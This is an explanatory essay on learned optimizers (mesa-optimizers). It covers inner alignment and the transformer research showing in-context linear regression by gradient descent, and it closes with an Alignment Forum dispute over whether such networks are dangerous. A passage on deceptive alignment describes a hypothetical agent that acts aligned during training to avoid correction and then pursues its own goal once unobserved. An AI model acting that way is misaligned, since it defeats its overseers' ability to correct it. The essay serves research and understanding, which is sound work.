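# Learned optimizers that fit data in context and learned optimizers that pursue goals in the world

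## What a learned optimizer is and why its target matters

A learned optimizer is a trained neural network that itself searches through candidate answers, settings or plans and keeps the ones that score well on some objective. AI safety researchers also call it a "mesa-optimizer", with "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". They study such networks because training, rather than a programmer, sets this inner objective, and it may differ from the one the developers trained for. How much harm the difference could do depends a good deal on what the network searches for. Learned optimizers include both a network that looks for the straight line that best fits some numbers and one that looks for ways to change its surroundings.

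### Training as a search

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, and a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, determines what it computes. At first the weights are more or less random and the output is useless. In a procedure called gradient descent, a training program feeds the network examples, measures how bad each output is (the loss), and calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss. It makes those changes and repeats the process with more examples, often millions of times. In reinforcement learning, where the network chooses actions such as moves in a game, the program adjusts the weights to raise a reward instead of lowering a loss.

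Training is therefore a search through possible settings of the weights, each of which amounts to a different program. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues call the search procedure the base optimizer and the loss or reward that guides it the base objective. They then ask what happens if the program that training finds also performs a search.

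"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans, strategies or the like for elements that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Gradient descent qualifies because it searches over weights and scores them by the loss, and a route planner qualifies too. Most image classifiers do not. Training reduced their error rate, but they don't compare candidates against a goal when they label a photograph.

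The definition concerns what goes on inside a system, not its effects. The standard illustration is a bottle cap, which isn't an optimizer even though its results might suggest that it optimizes for keeping water in. Water stays in a capped bottle far more reliably than in an open one, but the cap is just a rigid object, as Daniel Filan points out in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, a 2018 post that credits the example to Abram Demski. The cap does no searching itself, although its designer searched for a shape that would hold water. Filan's own liver is an example that is harder to dismiss. It would be odd to say that the liver optimizes his bank balance, even though he would earn no money if it stopped working and it is hard to imagine anything else it could do that would make him much richer.

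This mattered to Filan because a programmer might train a controller to earn reward without noticing that it chooses actions by a different criterion, which had so far led to the same actions. A test that examines the algorithm could reveal this before anyone ran the system, whereas a behavioural test could reveal it only once the behaviour occurred. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger gave a related reason for examining a network's internals. Two networks can act identically throughout training, one by searching and the other by following rules of thumb, and then act quite differently in a situation that is new to both.

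The definition has unclear boundaries. The essay *Selection vs Control* points out that it covers processes that select among candidates but leaves out processes of control, such as a thermostat, which steers a temperature without comparing alternatives. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* gives another awkward case, a chess grandmaster with one second per move. The grandmaster has no time to search a tree of moves and relies on habits, many of which formed through years of explicit search. The essay suggests that optimization in present networks may be similar, with fragments and approximations of a search instead of a clean one. Hubinger and colleagues conceded that "optimizer" had no general and precise definition. They said that this, together with how little anyone could learn from a network's internals, would make it hard to tell whether a given model was one. They also left open whether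 search is necessary or sufficient for what they feared, strong optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective.

### How a learned objective can part from the base objective

If a trained network does contain a search, the criterion which that search uses is the learned objective, or mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues write the relation between the two objectives as a pair of nested maximizations:

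$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\right], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the weights and π for a policy, a rule that turns what the network observes into what it does. On the right, the network's own search picks the policy that does best by the learned objective. This simplifies by assuming that the inner search is perfect. On the left, training picks the weights whose policy does best by the base objective. The learned objective does not appear on the left. Training acts on it only through the behaviour it leads to, and does not rule out any learned objective that leads to good behaviour on the training examples.

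The same paper gives a toy example of how this can go wrong. An agent learns to find its way through mazes and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in the training mazes happens to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" always give the same reward, and the training data doesn't favour either objective. The agent is then put in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. It may go to a blue door, in which case its learned objective agrees with the base objective outside the training mazes too. Or it may go skilfully to the red objects every time, which the paper calls pseudo-alignment. The agent might also get lost, but that is an ordinary failure to carry a skill over to new conditions, whereas a pseudo-aligned agent keeps its skill and uses it to pursue the wrong objective.

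More varied mazes would help with doors, but perhaps not in every case. In another of the paper's examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. The training environment contains evidence of this in the timing of the reward. But training selects the agent by its output, and an agent that maximizes button presses behaves exactly like one that maximizes lamplight.

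The inner alignment problem is the task of closing the gap between the base objective and the learned one. Outer alignment is the older task of choosing a base objective that captures what the developers want. The maze agent could fail at inner alignment even if outer alignment were solved, since a reward for reaching doors may be exactly what its developers intended.

The usual analogy is evolution, which selected organisms for passing on their genes. In the popular account in Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers*, it worked for a long time through fixed behaviours, such as growing towards light. Later it produced humans, who make plans, but more for food, comfort and company than for spreading their genes, and some decide to have no children. Hubinger and colleagues describe the analogy as evocative but unable to survive intense scrutiny, and it seems best to take it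 that way.

### Forward passes, attention and in-context learning

Much of the evidence about learned optimizers comes from transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer cuts its input into pieces called tokens, which for text are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these lists, one layer after another. The numbers at each stage are the network's activations, and one run from input to output is a forward pass. A language model writes a paragraph by making one forward pass for each token and adding the new token to the text before the next pass. The weights stay the same throughout, so only the activations change with the input.

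Attention moves information between tokens. For each position in the input, the layer scores the relevance of every position it can draw on, converts the scores into proportions that sum to one, and blends information from those positions in those proportions. It then adds the blend to the list of numbers at the original position. This lets a token near the end of a long text use information from near the beginning. The weights determine what counts as relevant and what information is passed.

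Suppose a model has to continue the input "2 gives 5, 3 gives 7, 10 gives". A good continuation is 21, because doubling and adding one fits both pairs. The rule may not have appeared in training, and the model's weights don't change while it reads. Improving from examples in the input alone is called in-context learning. It became widely known in 2020, when OpenAI presented its language model GPT-3 as a "few-shot learner", meaning one that does better at a task after seeing a few solved examples. Textbook categories separate in-context learning from search. For example, a 2024 lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare lists it with prompting and feedback control as ways of adapting a model during use, and puts search methods such as beam search under a separate heading.

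OpenAI showed that in-context learning works but did not explain how. The post *Gradient Descent in Activation Space* describes one proposal, which is that the model does something like training within a forward pass. Just as training adjusts the weights a little at every step, the model would adjust its activations a little at every layer, each time bringing an implicit rule closer to the examples. If so, a transformer would contain a learned optimizer that nobody had planned. But as with the bottle cap, behaviour alone can't show that optimization is happening. A fixed formula or a store of familiar patterns could also make a model improve with more examples, so someone has to look at the computation to find out.

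### Three questions to ask of a learned optimizer

Suppose that the model in the number example does search. It searches a space of rules, say all combinations of a multiplier and a constant, and scores each rule by how closely it reproduces the pairs in the input. The model's output is a number on a screen. A learned optimizer that looks for a model or a set of parameters to match the data in its input is a data-fitting optimizer.

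The maze agent differs on each count, at least if it finds its way by planning. It searches over routes and scores each one by where it would end up, so it must predict the results of its own moves. Its output is a move that changes the state of the maze. Such an agent is a world-directed optimizer, meaning that it scores plans or actions by the states of an environment that they would bring about. The environment may be a simulation, so the label does not by itself imply danger.

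To describe a learned optimizer, we can ask what the network searches, what it scores, and what its output can affect. The last two questions need separate answers. Traders may act on a forecast of next month's wheat price and move the price, even if the search that produced the forecast scored only fit to past data. Conversely, a planner may score future states of the world in great detail but have no way to affect them.

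The 2019 definition makes none of these distinctions. It allows the search to be over weights, parameters or plans, and its two standard examples are gradient descent and planning. But the 2019 paper identifies the most worrying learned optimizers as those "with objective functions and optimization procedures that generalize to the real world". The objective has to apply to real situations, and the search has to keep working in them. A line-fitter may keep working for any numbers it is given, but its objective is about numbers in an input. A maze planner has an objective about an environment, but that objective may mean nothing outside mazes. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a similar worry, that future systems of human-level generality or beyond might learn internally represented goals that conflict with human interests and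 carry over beyond the situations of training.

Whether a learned optimizer has a reason to deceive also depends on what its search scores. In the interview with AXRP, Hubinger described an agent that has learned to head for a green arrow, which in training always marked the exit of the maze. The agent works out that training will alter it unless it heads for the exit itself, so it does that until training ends, then goes after arrows once nobody can correct it. This is called deceptive alignment. It requires an objective that extends beyond the present run, so that being altered now would make the agent less likely to achieve that objective later. A search that scores only how well a rule fits the examples in one input has no such objective. The paper acknowledged that in 2019 this was all speculation about future systems, and that no machine learning system of the time produced dangerous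 learned optimizers.

### The claim about AI services

The distinction also bears on a proposal for how to build advanced AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that general intelligence need not take the form of one agent with goals of its own. It could come from a large collection of AI services, including services that develop other services, a model he called Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. In the short definition that Kaj Sotala (2020) posted on the Alignment Forum, a service delivers bounded results for some task, with bounded resources and in bounded time. Drexler's main example is translation. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but its job is to turn one text into another, and there is little to gain from treating it as an agent that tries to bring about some future state of the world.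 Drexler claimed that developers who keep to this pattern can have the capabilities of a general agent while avoiding the classic risks of one that modifies itself and maximizes a goal. He still saw risks in services, including the unintended emergence of agent-like behaviour among them.

Hubinger and colleagues suggested that narrow services might make learned optimizers less likely, because varied training environments seem to favour such optimizers. They also noted that a service could turn out to contain one. Whether that would matter depends on what the optimizer is like. Does a network that fits a rule to its input pose the same kind of risk as one that plans its effects on the world, or do the two share only the name "learned optimizer"? And if a powerful search can stay within the task it serves, does that support Drexler's claim, or does the presence of any such search in a supposedly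 simple service count against it?

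## A transformer that does linear regression by gradient descent

The clearest example of a data-fitting optimizer is a very small transformer that learned to fit linear rules. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) first worked out mathematically how a single attention layer could perform a step of gradient descent on the examples in its input. They then trained such layers on regression problems and found that the layers had learned that step.

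### From a gradient step to an attention layer

Suppose the input holds N examples, each with an input x and a label y, followed by a query whose label is missing. A linear model predicts the label as Wx. If x and y are single numbers, W is the slope of a line through the origin. If they are lists of numbers, W is a matrix and the formulas stay the same. The model's loss on the examples is

$$L(W)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert Wx_i-y_i\rVert^2$$

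One step of gradient descent changes W in the direction that lowers this loss fastest. A number η, the step size, determines how far:

$$\Delta W=-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wx_i-y_i)\,x_i^\top$$

Each example contributes its error multiplied by its input. If W starts at zero, the error on each example is just minus its label, so after one step the weights are η/N times the sum of every label multiplied by its input. Applying those weights to the query gives

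$$\hat y_q=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\,(x_i^\top x_q)$$

W no longer appears in the formula. To get the prediction, we take the dot product of the query with each example's input, weight that example's label by the result, and add up the weighted labels.

Attention computes something very close to this sum. An attention layer scores each position by how well its key matches the current token's query, then adds up the positions' values, weighted by their scores. Keys, queries and values are lists of numbers computed from the tokens. If the keys are the example inputs, the values are the labels and the query is the query input, the layer computes the sum above, except that a standard layer first turns its scores into proportions with a function called softmax. Von Oswald and colleagues left out the softmax, which makes the layer "linear attention".

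Take the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query 3. The rule is doubling, so the right answer is 6. At W = 0 the gradient is the average of (0 − 2) × 1 and (0 − 4) × 2, which is −5. A step size of 0.4 moves the weight to 2, and the prediction is 6 at once. The attention layer reaches the same number without a weight. Its match scores are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6, the weighted labels add up to 2 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 30, and multiplying by 0.4/2 gives 6. (With softmax, the two scores would become proportions of about 5% and 95%, and the blend of the labels 2 and 4 would come to 3.9. No such blend can exceed 4 unless the layer rescales it afterwards.)

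The step size of 0.4 works well because it is 1 divided by the mean squared input, which is 2.5 here. With a step size of 0.2, each step removes only half of the remaining error, so the weight goes to 1 and then 1.5, and the prediction to 3 and then 4.5. Above 0.8, each step overshoots by more than the last and the weight diverges. The best step size depends on the data, but a layer of this kind has a single step size built into its weights and must use it on every dataset. This limitation explains several of the results below.

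A second step requires a second layer, and it is not obvious how that layer could continue, since the network has nowhere stored the weight it reached. The solution is to change the labels instead. A model that has moved by ΔW makes the same errors on the old labels as the unmoved model makes on labels reduced by ΔWx. So each layer subtracts from every label the part that the step has explained, and the next layer starts again from zero on what remains. The query token has a 0 in place of its label and goes through the same subtraction, so it accumulates the prediction with a minus sign, which the network reverses at the end. With a step size of 0.2:

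| | First example | Second example | Query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 2) | (2, 4) | (3, 0) |
| After one layer | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, −3) |
| After two layers | (1, 0.5) | (2, 1) | (3, −4.5) |

The weight matrices that do this are simple. Each token stacks an input x on top of its label y, and

$$W_K=W_Q=\begin{pmatrix}I&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\W_0&-I\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=\frac{\eta}{N}I$$

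The key and query matrices keep the input x and discard the label y. The value matrix uses the starting weight W₀ to compute the model's current error, and the projection P scales the result. The construction assumes that each example's x and y arrive in the same token, and that keys and values come only from the examples, not from the query.

For this layer, the answers to the report's three questions are that the candidates are linear models, the score is squared error on the examples in the input, and the output is one number. The score doesn't depend on what happens after the layer outputs that number. Researchers disagree about whether a single step of fixed size counts as a search.

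### What trained layers learned

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training might never find them. To test this, von Oswald and colleagues trained layers on a stream of regression instances, each with its own random, hidden linear rule from ten inputs to one output. Each instance had ten noiseless examples, with inputs drawn from between −1 and 1. The training loss measured only the error on the query. Every batch contained new instances, so a network could not do well by memorizing particular rules.

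For comparison, the researchers built a layer with the constructed weights and chose the step size that gave it the lowest loss over 10,000 instances. On another 10,000 instances, the trained layer's predictions almost exactly matched the constructed layer's. The sensitivity of the predictions to the query also matched almost exactly. For a linear model, this sensitivity reveals the weights the layer inferred from the examples.

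Two layers can compute the same answers in different ways, so the researchers also compared the weights. Some differences in weights don't matter, because doubling one product of matrices and halving another leaves the output unchanged. After the researchers corrected for this, the trained matrices looked like the constructed ones, and a layer with the average of the two sets of weights had the same loss as either.

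They also gave both layers data unlike anything in training: larger inputs, larger rules, and inputs from differently shaped distributions. The losses of both layers rose together. A step size that suits inputs between −1 and 1 overshoots on larger ones, as in the example of doubling, so failing in the same way as gradient descent is better evidence that the trained layer implements it than success would have been. When the researchers applied each layer repeatedly, both diverged quickly, but when they scaled each update to 0.75 of its size, both reduced the loss steadily for 50 rounds.

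For a single layer, the evidence for a match is about as strong as this kind of evidence gets. But one layer of linear attention can do little except add up values weighted by match scores, so it could have learned only a narrow range of things. The paper points out that one step of gradient descent, starting from zero, is equivalent to kernel smoothing, a statistical method from the 1960s that predicts by weighting known labels according to similarity. At this depth, "it optimizes" and "it applies a fixed formula" describe the same arithmetic, and the two descriptions differ only if a network improves its answer over several layers.

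Networks with several layers did improve their answers, and they beat the same number of steps of plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues trained one network that applied a single layer twice and another with five separate layers. Early in training both resembled plain gradient descent, but by the end they resembled it less. A variant that the researchers named GD++ described them much better. Before each step it also changes the inputs, according to

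$$x_j\leftarrow(I-\gamma XX^\top)\,x_j$$

where X holds all the example inputs and γ is a single number. With ten inputs, the loss is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others, and a step size that is safe in the steep directions makes slow progress in the flat ones. GD++ evens them out. It turns a curvature of λ into λ(1 − γλ)². For instances with 25 examples, the paper reports curvatures from about 0.1 to 7.7 and a learned γ of about 0.1. The formula then reduces 7.7 to about 0.4 and hardly changes 0.1. The steepest direction ends up at most about 16 times as steep as the flattest, instead of about 80 times.

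GD++ matched the two-pass network in its predictions, its weights and its behaviour on unfamiliar data. It matched the five-layer network almost as well, but only after the researchers tuned a step size and a γ for each layer, ten numbers in all. Averaging the trained network's weights with the constructed ones also raised the loss this time. I trust this match less, partly because ten adjustable numbers make a match easier to find.

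The correspondence with gradient descent also weakened as the networks became more like ordinary transformers. With softmax, an attention layer with one head (one set of key, query and value matrices) could not match a single gradient step. Two heads came closer. Each head's combined key and query matrix had unwanted off-diagonal entries, but those in one head were nearly the negatives of those in the other, so the sum of the two matrices was close to the diagonal matrix in the construction. LayerNorm, a standard operation that rescales each token's numbers, also worsened both the performance and the match with gradient descent.

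In a further experiment, a small conventional network processed each token before the attention layer, and the combination could fit sine waves. The small network transformed the inputs so that a linear model could fit the data, and the attention layer then behaved much like a gradient step on that model. Another experiment supplied inputs and labels as separate tokens. A two-layer network learned to copy each label next to its input in the first layer and take one gradient step in the second. Its loss matched the loss after one gradient step, not two, and training took about ten times as long.

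### The same step from next-token prediction

All these networks were trained on explicit regression problems, whereas language models are trained to predict the next token of a text. In a follow-up, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) asked whether next-token prediction would produce the same mechanism. They generated sequences in which each state was a linear transformation of the previous one plus noise, with a new random transformation for each sequence. The network had to predict each next state from the states so far.

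Nobody marks out examples in such a sequence, but any two neighbouring states can serve as an input and its label. The loss that a data-fitting optimizer would use at time t is

$$L_t(\Phi)=\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}\tfrac12\lVert s_{t'+1}-\Phi s_{t'}\rVert^2$$

where s is a state and Φ is the network's running estimate of the transformation. The researchers first gave one linear attention layer tokens that already contained both the current and the previous state. After training, it carried out one gradient step on this loss almost exactly, with a step size and a starting estimate that it had also learned.

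With ordinary tokens, the network had to assemble the pairs itself, and it did so in its first layer. A linear decoder could recover the previous state almost perfectly from that layer's output. When the researchers hid part of each state, so that predicting the next one required more of the past, the first layer gathered more past states. This copying is also the first half of the "induction head", a two-layer circuit that Olsson and colleagues had found in transformers and linked to in-context learning in language models. So part of the mechanism seems to occur in language models too, though their later layers may use it differently.

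Several layers raise a difficulty here, because each position can use only earlier positions, and stacking plain gradient steps under that restriction gives a slow and biased procedure. The paper proposes a different division of labour. In the example of doubling, one step was enough because the step size was the inverse of the mean squared input. With many inputs, the inverse is a matrix, and the layers can spend their depth on computing

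$$\left(S_{t-1}S_{t-1}^\top+\tfrac{1}{\lambda}I\right)^{-1}s_t$$

where S holds the past states and the term with λ keeps the estimate from becoming extreme. Each layer adds a term to a series that approaches this quantity. A single gradient step at the end then gives the best linear fit to everything in the context.

The evidence for the trained networks was good but less direct than for a single layer. Linear decoders recovered increasingly accurate estimates of the next state from deeper layers, though we would expect that of almost any network that does useful work layer by layer. The decoders also recovered increasingly accurate approximations of the matrix-adjusted state above, which is stronger evidence because it's hard to see why a network would compute that for another purpose. In networks with only linear attention, 16 numbers per head reproduced nearly everything that 3,200 weights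 did. In full transformers with softmax, the error fell with longer contexts in almost the same way as the error of the proposed procedure with the same number of steps, even though the researchers had tuned the procedure to predict well, not to imitate the transformers.

They also tested a rival explanation, that the transformer acts as a complete induction head, which predicts by finding the most similar past states and blending what came next. This method needs softmax to pick out close matches, and it works badly when states have many dimensions because close matches become rare. But replacing a softmax layer with a linear one barely changed performance on high-dimensional states, unless it was the first layer, which does the copying. That fits gradient descent on a linear model much better than it fits retrieval.

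The trained networks could also learn from ordinary regression examples given in sequence, although they hadn't been trained to do so. Their predictions improved as the examples accumulated, after a brief initial rise in error. The researchers traced this rise to the copying layer, which pairs every token with the next one and therefore pairs each example's label with the unrelated input that follows it. Adding a trained separator token between examples improved the results considerably. Language models show a similar early rise in error.

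The paper presents the mechanism as a concrete toy model of the mesa-optimizers that Hubinger and colleagues described. It acknowledges that the finding needs further study outside controlled settings like this one.

### A proof, and where it stops

Neither paper proved that training must arrive at the gradient step. Zheng, Huang and colleagues proved this in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) for one layer of linear attention under certain conditions, and showed what happens when those conditions fail. In their sequences, each state is W times the previous one, without noise. W multiplies each coordinate by its own complex number of magnitude one, so the coordinate rotates but keeps its magnitude.

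What matters for the proof is how the first state is chosen. If its coordinates are independent, have the same distribution with mean zero, and don't have infinite moments, then training converges on a layer that takes one gradient step from zero on the least-squares loss. The reason is that, under this condition, the weights that would mix different coordinates receive no push from training and stay at zero. The layer then has only its step size left to learn. For long sequences this comes out as

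$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[x^4]}{\mathbb{E}[x^6]}$$

where x is a coordinate of the first state.

Learning gradient descent does not guarantee good predictions. If the first state comes from a normal distribution, the layer's prediction is on average only a fifth of the right answer, however long the context. For a variance of 1, the formula gives a step size of 3/15, or 0.2. In a long context, the prediction for a coordinate of magnitude m is then 0.2m² times the right answer, which is 20% of it for a magnitude of 1, 80% for 2, and 180% for 3. The right step size would be 1/m², which changes from sequence to sequence, but the layer has one step size for all of them. Training finds a compromise that favours large coordinates, because errors on those add the most to the loss.

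The layer succeeds when the same step size is right for every sequence. Zheng and colleagues give the example of first states with a single non-zero coordinate that is always c or −c. The right step size is then always 1/c², and in long contexts the prediction approaches the true next state.

They also considered sequences that all start from the same state, a list of ones. The condition fails for these sequences, and they proved that the layer does not learn plain gradient descent on the least-squares loss. In their simulations, the mixing weights became non-zero, and the layer appeared to do something like gradient descent on adjusted inputs. When they held those weights fixed during training, the layer learned plain gradient descent again. The proofs assume that training starts from specially arranged weights, but simulations from ordinary random weights produced layers with the same structure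 and the same test results. The proofs cover only a single layer without softmax, so they don't show what a deep transformer would learn, even on these sequences.

### The case against gradient descent in language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish two claims. The weaker claim is that, for a given task, some setting of a transformer's weights makes it perform gradient descent on its context. The constructions establish this for linear regression. The stronger claim is that models trained on ordinary text learn to do this on their own, for any well-defined task. Dai and colleagues had claimed something similar when they described in-context learning in GPT models as implicit fine-tuning, meaning further training on the examples. Shen and colleagues argued that evidence for the weaker claim does little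 to support the stronger one.

Part of their case is that the construction's weights differ from those of real models. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, an open language model with seven billion weights, the construction would set more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices to zero, but the real matrices are far denser. The scaling factor η/N would also have to change with the number of examples. I don't find the density argument convincing, because a network can carry out the same computation in a different coordinate system, in which the matrices would not look sparse.

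The order of the examples is a better test. The gradient of a loss averaged over all the examples doesn't depend on their order, so a model that learned by gradient descent on that loss would give the same answer for every order, but language models' answers change with the order. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight examples from a news classification dataset in ten different orders, and its output probabilities varied much more than when they fine-tuned the model on the same examples, even with versions of gradient descent that are somewhat sensitive to order.

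That is evidence against an exact equivalence with ordinary gradient descent, but weaker evidence against the mechanism in the follow-up paper. In that mechanism, each position can use information only from earlier positions, so a network of several layers treats early and late examples differently. An approximate procedure of this sort could therefore depend on the order of the examples.

Shen and colleagues also directly compared how LLaMA-7B behaves after in-context learning and after fine-tuning. They gave the model between one and eight examples from four text classification datasets, either in its input or as fine-tuning data, and measured its accuracy and recorded its ten most probable next tokens. In one version they fine-tuned the whole model. In others they changed only the value matrix of one layer, since earlier work had suggested that an inner model might be there. Every version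 differed clearly from in-context learning. The lists of probable tokens overlapped less between fine-tuning and in-context learning than between two runs of in-context learning with the examples in different orders.

The model was also more accurate in most settings with the examples in its input than after fine-tuning on them. On a dataset of film reviews, fine-tuning on eight examples gave an accuracy of 49%, and fine-tuning on 512 gave 75%. Shen and colleagues suggest that a model with examples in its input may use them mainly to recognise which task it faces, and then rely on what it already knows. This is plausible for film reviews, because a model trained on many reviews hardly needs eight examples to learn what makes one positive. But the network has to infer a random linear rule from its input, because earlier training can't reveal it.

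The researchers acknowledge that fine-tuning LLaMA's own weights may be the wrong comparison. If a language model fits a small inner model within its activations, nobody knows where to look for it, and trying every subset of the weights is not feasible. They also concede that a claim about any task and any model was perhaps too strong to be a fair target. They concluded that the equivalence remained an open hypothesis. The tests make it unlikely that LLaMA-7B handled these examples as fine-tuning would have, but they don't rule out that it does something like regression when a problem calls for it.

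There is also evidence that even small networks can learn methods other than gradient descent. Shen and colleagues cite work by Akyürek and colleagues, who trained transformers on linear regression and found that only the smaller ones showed behaviour like gradient descent. The larger ones came closer to the exact least-squares solution. Such a network would still be fitting a model to its data.

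### Networks with the solver built in

Some researchers have since taken the opposite approach and put the fitting procedure into the network on purpose. The most direct example is von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*. In their network a "Mesa layer" takes the place of attention. At every token, the layer finds the linear model that best fits all the pairs of keys and values so far:

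$$\hat\Phi_t=\arg\min_\Phi\;\tfrac12\sum_{t'=1}^{t}\zeta_{tt'}\lVert v_{t'}-\Phi k_{t'}\rVert^2+\tfrac12\mathrm{Tr}(\Phi\Lambda\Phi^\top)$$

Here k and v are keys and values, ζ makes older pairs count less, and the last term penalizes large weights. The layer fits the model without a step size, then applies it to the current query. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), with no fading and a negligible last term, it would find a weight of 10/5 = 2 and predict 6 for the query 3.

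The 2023 follow-up introduced an earlier version of this layer, but training it was very slow because it had to process tokens one at a time. MesaNet uses the conjugate gradient method, a standard iterative method for solving linear equations, which modern chips can run for many tokens in parallel. The number of iterations can also vary with the input. When a trained model could stop as soon as the answer was accurate enough, it averaged about nine iterations and did as well as it had with a fixed 30.

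MesaNet is one of a family of alternatives to transformers that keep a memory of fixed size, whereas a transformer's memory grows with the length of the text. Several of the others can also be understood as fitting a model to the context, but more crudely. DeltaNet, for example, takes one gradient step per token on the squared error for the newest pair. Von Oswald and colleagues trained models with up to a billion weights on the same text and found that MesaNet's exact solution helped. MesaNet predicted text better on average than the fixed-memory networks without a layer that computes this solution, and about as well as a transformer.

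MesaNet did better than the transformer early in a text and worse later on, a difference the average doesn't show. On tests of recalling information from the input, the billion-weight MesaNet scored about 42% and the transformer about 52%. When the models had to unscramble words after seeing 100 solved examples, MesaNet scored about 10% and the transformer about 7%, but the transformer was better at translation from examples. MesaNet also needs extra computation, which the researchers name as the design's biggest shortcoming.

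These results show that solving small regression problems is a useful way to process language. They don't show that ordinary transformers do it, and the transformer's advantage in recall suggests that standard attention offers something that a fitted linear model of fixed size does not. MesaNet also only partly fits the definition of a learned optimizer because, as von Oswald and colleagues observe, its objectives are learned but its designers wrote the solver. Training determines the keys and values, which define the regression problem each part of the network solves. These problems turned out to differ widely from one part to another.

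More recent work applies the idea to "looped" transformers, which pass their activations through the same block of layers several times. In *Looped Transformers as Optimizers*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) treat the activations as the weights of a small model and each pass as a gradient step on those weights. They used this view to design OperLoop, a loop with an adjustable step size. For the same amount of training computation, OperLoop did better on average at generating text than the models they compared it with.

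Their framework is a way of designing networks and doesn't show what trained networks do. It describes even the plainest loop as gradient descent by defining the target of each step as whatever the block of layers outputs, and that description fits any block. Similarly, the MesaNet paper rewrites ordinary linear attention as gradient descent on a loss that only rewards outputs for pointing in the same direction as the values, without measuring an error. The regression experiments are more informative because they use a particular loss, the squared error on the examples, and a trained layer could have failed to match it.

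## The dispute over whether the regression network is a dangerous kind of optimizer

Von Oswald and colleagues posted the first version of their paper in December 2022. In the comments on a summary of it on the Alignment Forum, where AI safety researchers discuss their work, people disagreed about whether a network whose trained layers carry out gradient steps was the kind of learned optimizer that *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) had warned about. Nobody there disputed that a trained layer could carry out such a step.

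### The exchange on the Alignment Forum

A commenter called davidad thought the paper's main point was its "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice", and worried that readers would miss it. The argument is that gradient descent is an optimization algorithm and the trained layers ran it.

Another participant granted this but thought it mattered little, because most functions are perfectly safe to optimize. Much of the fear of optimizers rests on instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to share intermediate steps, such as gaining power. Whether that tendency appears depends on the function being optimized. If a system grades its outputs by their predicted real-world results, gaining power may well improve the grade. But power would not help a system minimize (x² − 2)², the participant's example, which only requires finding a square root of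 two.

One respondent pointed out that the 2019 definition requires an internal search and an explicitly represented objective, and doesn't mention power or consequences. The respondent also argued that if only power-seeking systems counted as optimizers, the gradient descent that trains neural networks would not count either. The objector answered that the regression networks might well be optimizers, but that the worry had always been about a narrower group. The two positions are compatible, because the network can meet a definition that includes many harmless systems.

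The commenter nostalgebraist went further and denied that the network met the definition at all, because it had no explicitly represented objective. Some programs can take any function and compute its derivative, while others compute one fixed formula that happens to be the derivative of some function. The trained layer is a fixed formula, nostalgebraist argued, and nobody could redirect it from squared error to another loss. This amounts to requiring retargetable search, meaning a search procedure that can be given a different objective and will then pursue it. Without that requirement, the word "optimizer" becomes empty, since for any program someone can invent a function that is highest when the program does whatever it does.

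Von Oswald also wrote in the thread that the claim about understanding trained networks applied only to attention-only transformers on the paper's simple problems. The paper's wording nevertheless became bolder. The original abstract said that trained transformers "implement gradient descent in their forward pass", while the revised abstract of May 2023 said that they "become mesa-optimizers". *Dreams of AI alignment* lists "mesa objective" and "outer optimizer" among the field's suggestive names, and notes that "outer optimizer" may imply some intention. Part of the dispute is about whether a term with these associations is suitable for a layer that performs linear regression.

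### Whether the network contains its objective

Nostalgebraist was right about the circuit. It computes the errors that appear in the gradient of the squared loss, but never the loss itself. However, ordinary optimizers often don't use the loss either. In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint gives a short Python program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent on (x² − 2)². The program hard-codes the derivative, 4x(x² − 2). It also calculates the objective's value, but no later line uses it, so deleting that calculation wouldn't change the result. Most people would call this program an optimizer, although it too runs on a fixed formula that happens to be a derivative.

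The objection that such claims are empty is stronger against some other work. In *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, Blaine could not find which function the supposed gradient in Dai and colleagues' paper on GPT models was a gradient of. Blaine compared their description of attention to calling a rock in a pipe an optimizer and fearing that it would try to reduce the flow of all the water on Earth. The regression result does not have this problem because the researchers named the loss in advance. Blaine accepted the match for a single linear layer.

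It is also less clear than it looks what the layer's fixed objective is. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the squared loss works out as

$$L(W)=\tfrac54(W-2)^2$$

If the labels are 3 and 6 instead, it is

$$L(W)=\tfrac54(W-3)^2$$

Two inputs can define different objectives as functions of the weights W, with different minima, and the same layer moves towards whichever one its input defines. The input cannot change the form of the loss, which is always quadratic. With enough examples, it can specify any bowl-shaped quadratic function of the weights (for a rule with one output, and apart from a constant that doesn't affect the minimum). A single step from zero depends only on the slope at the starting point, but the result of a stack of layers depends on the shape of the whole bowl. The network is therefore retargetable within one family of objectives, and whether that is enough depends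 on whether the labels count as data or as part of the objective.

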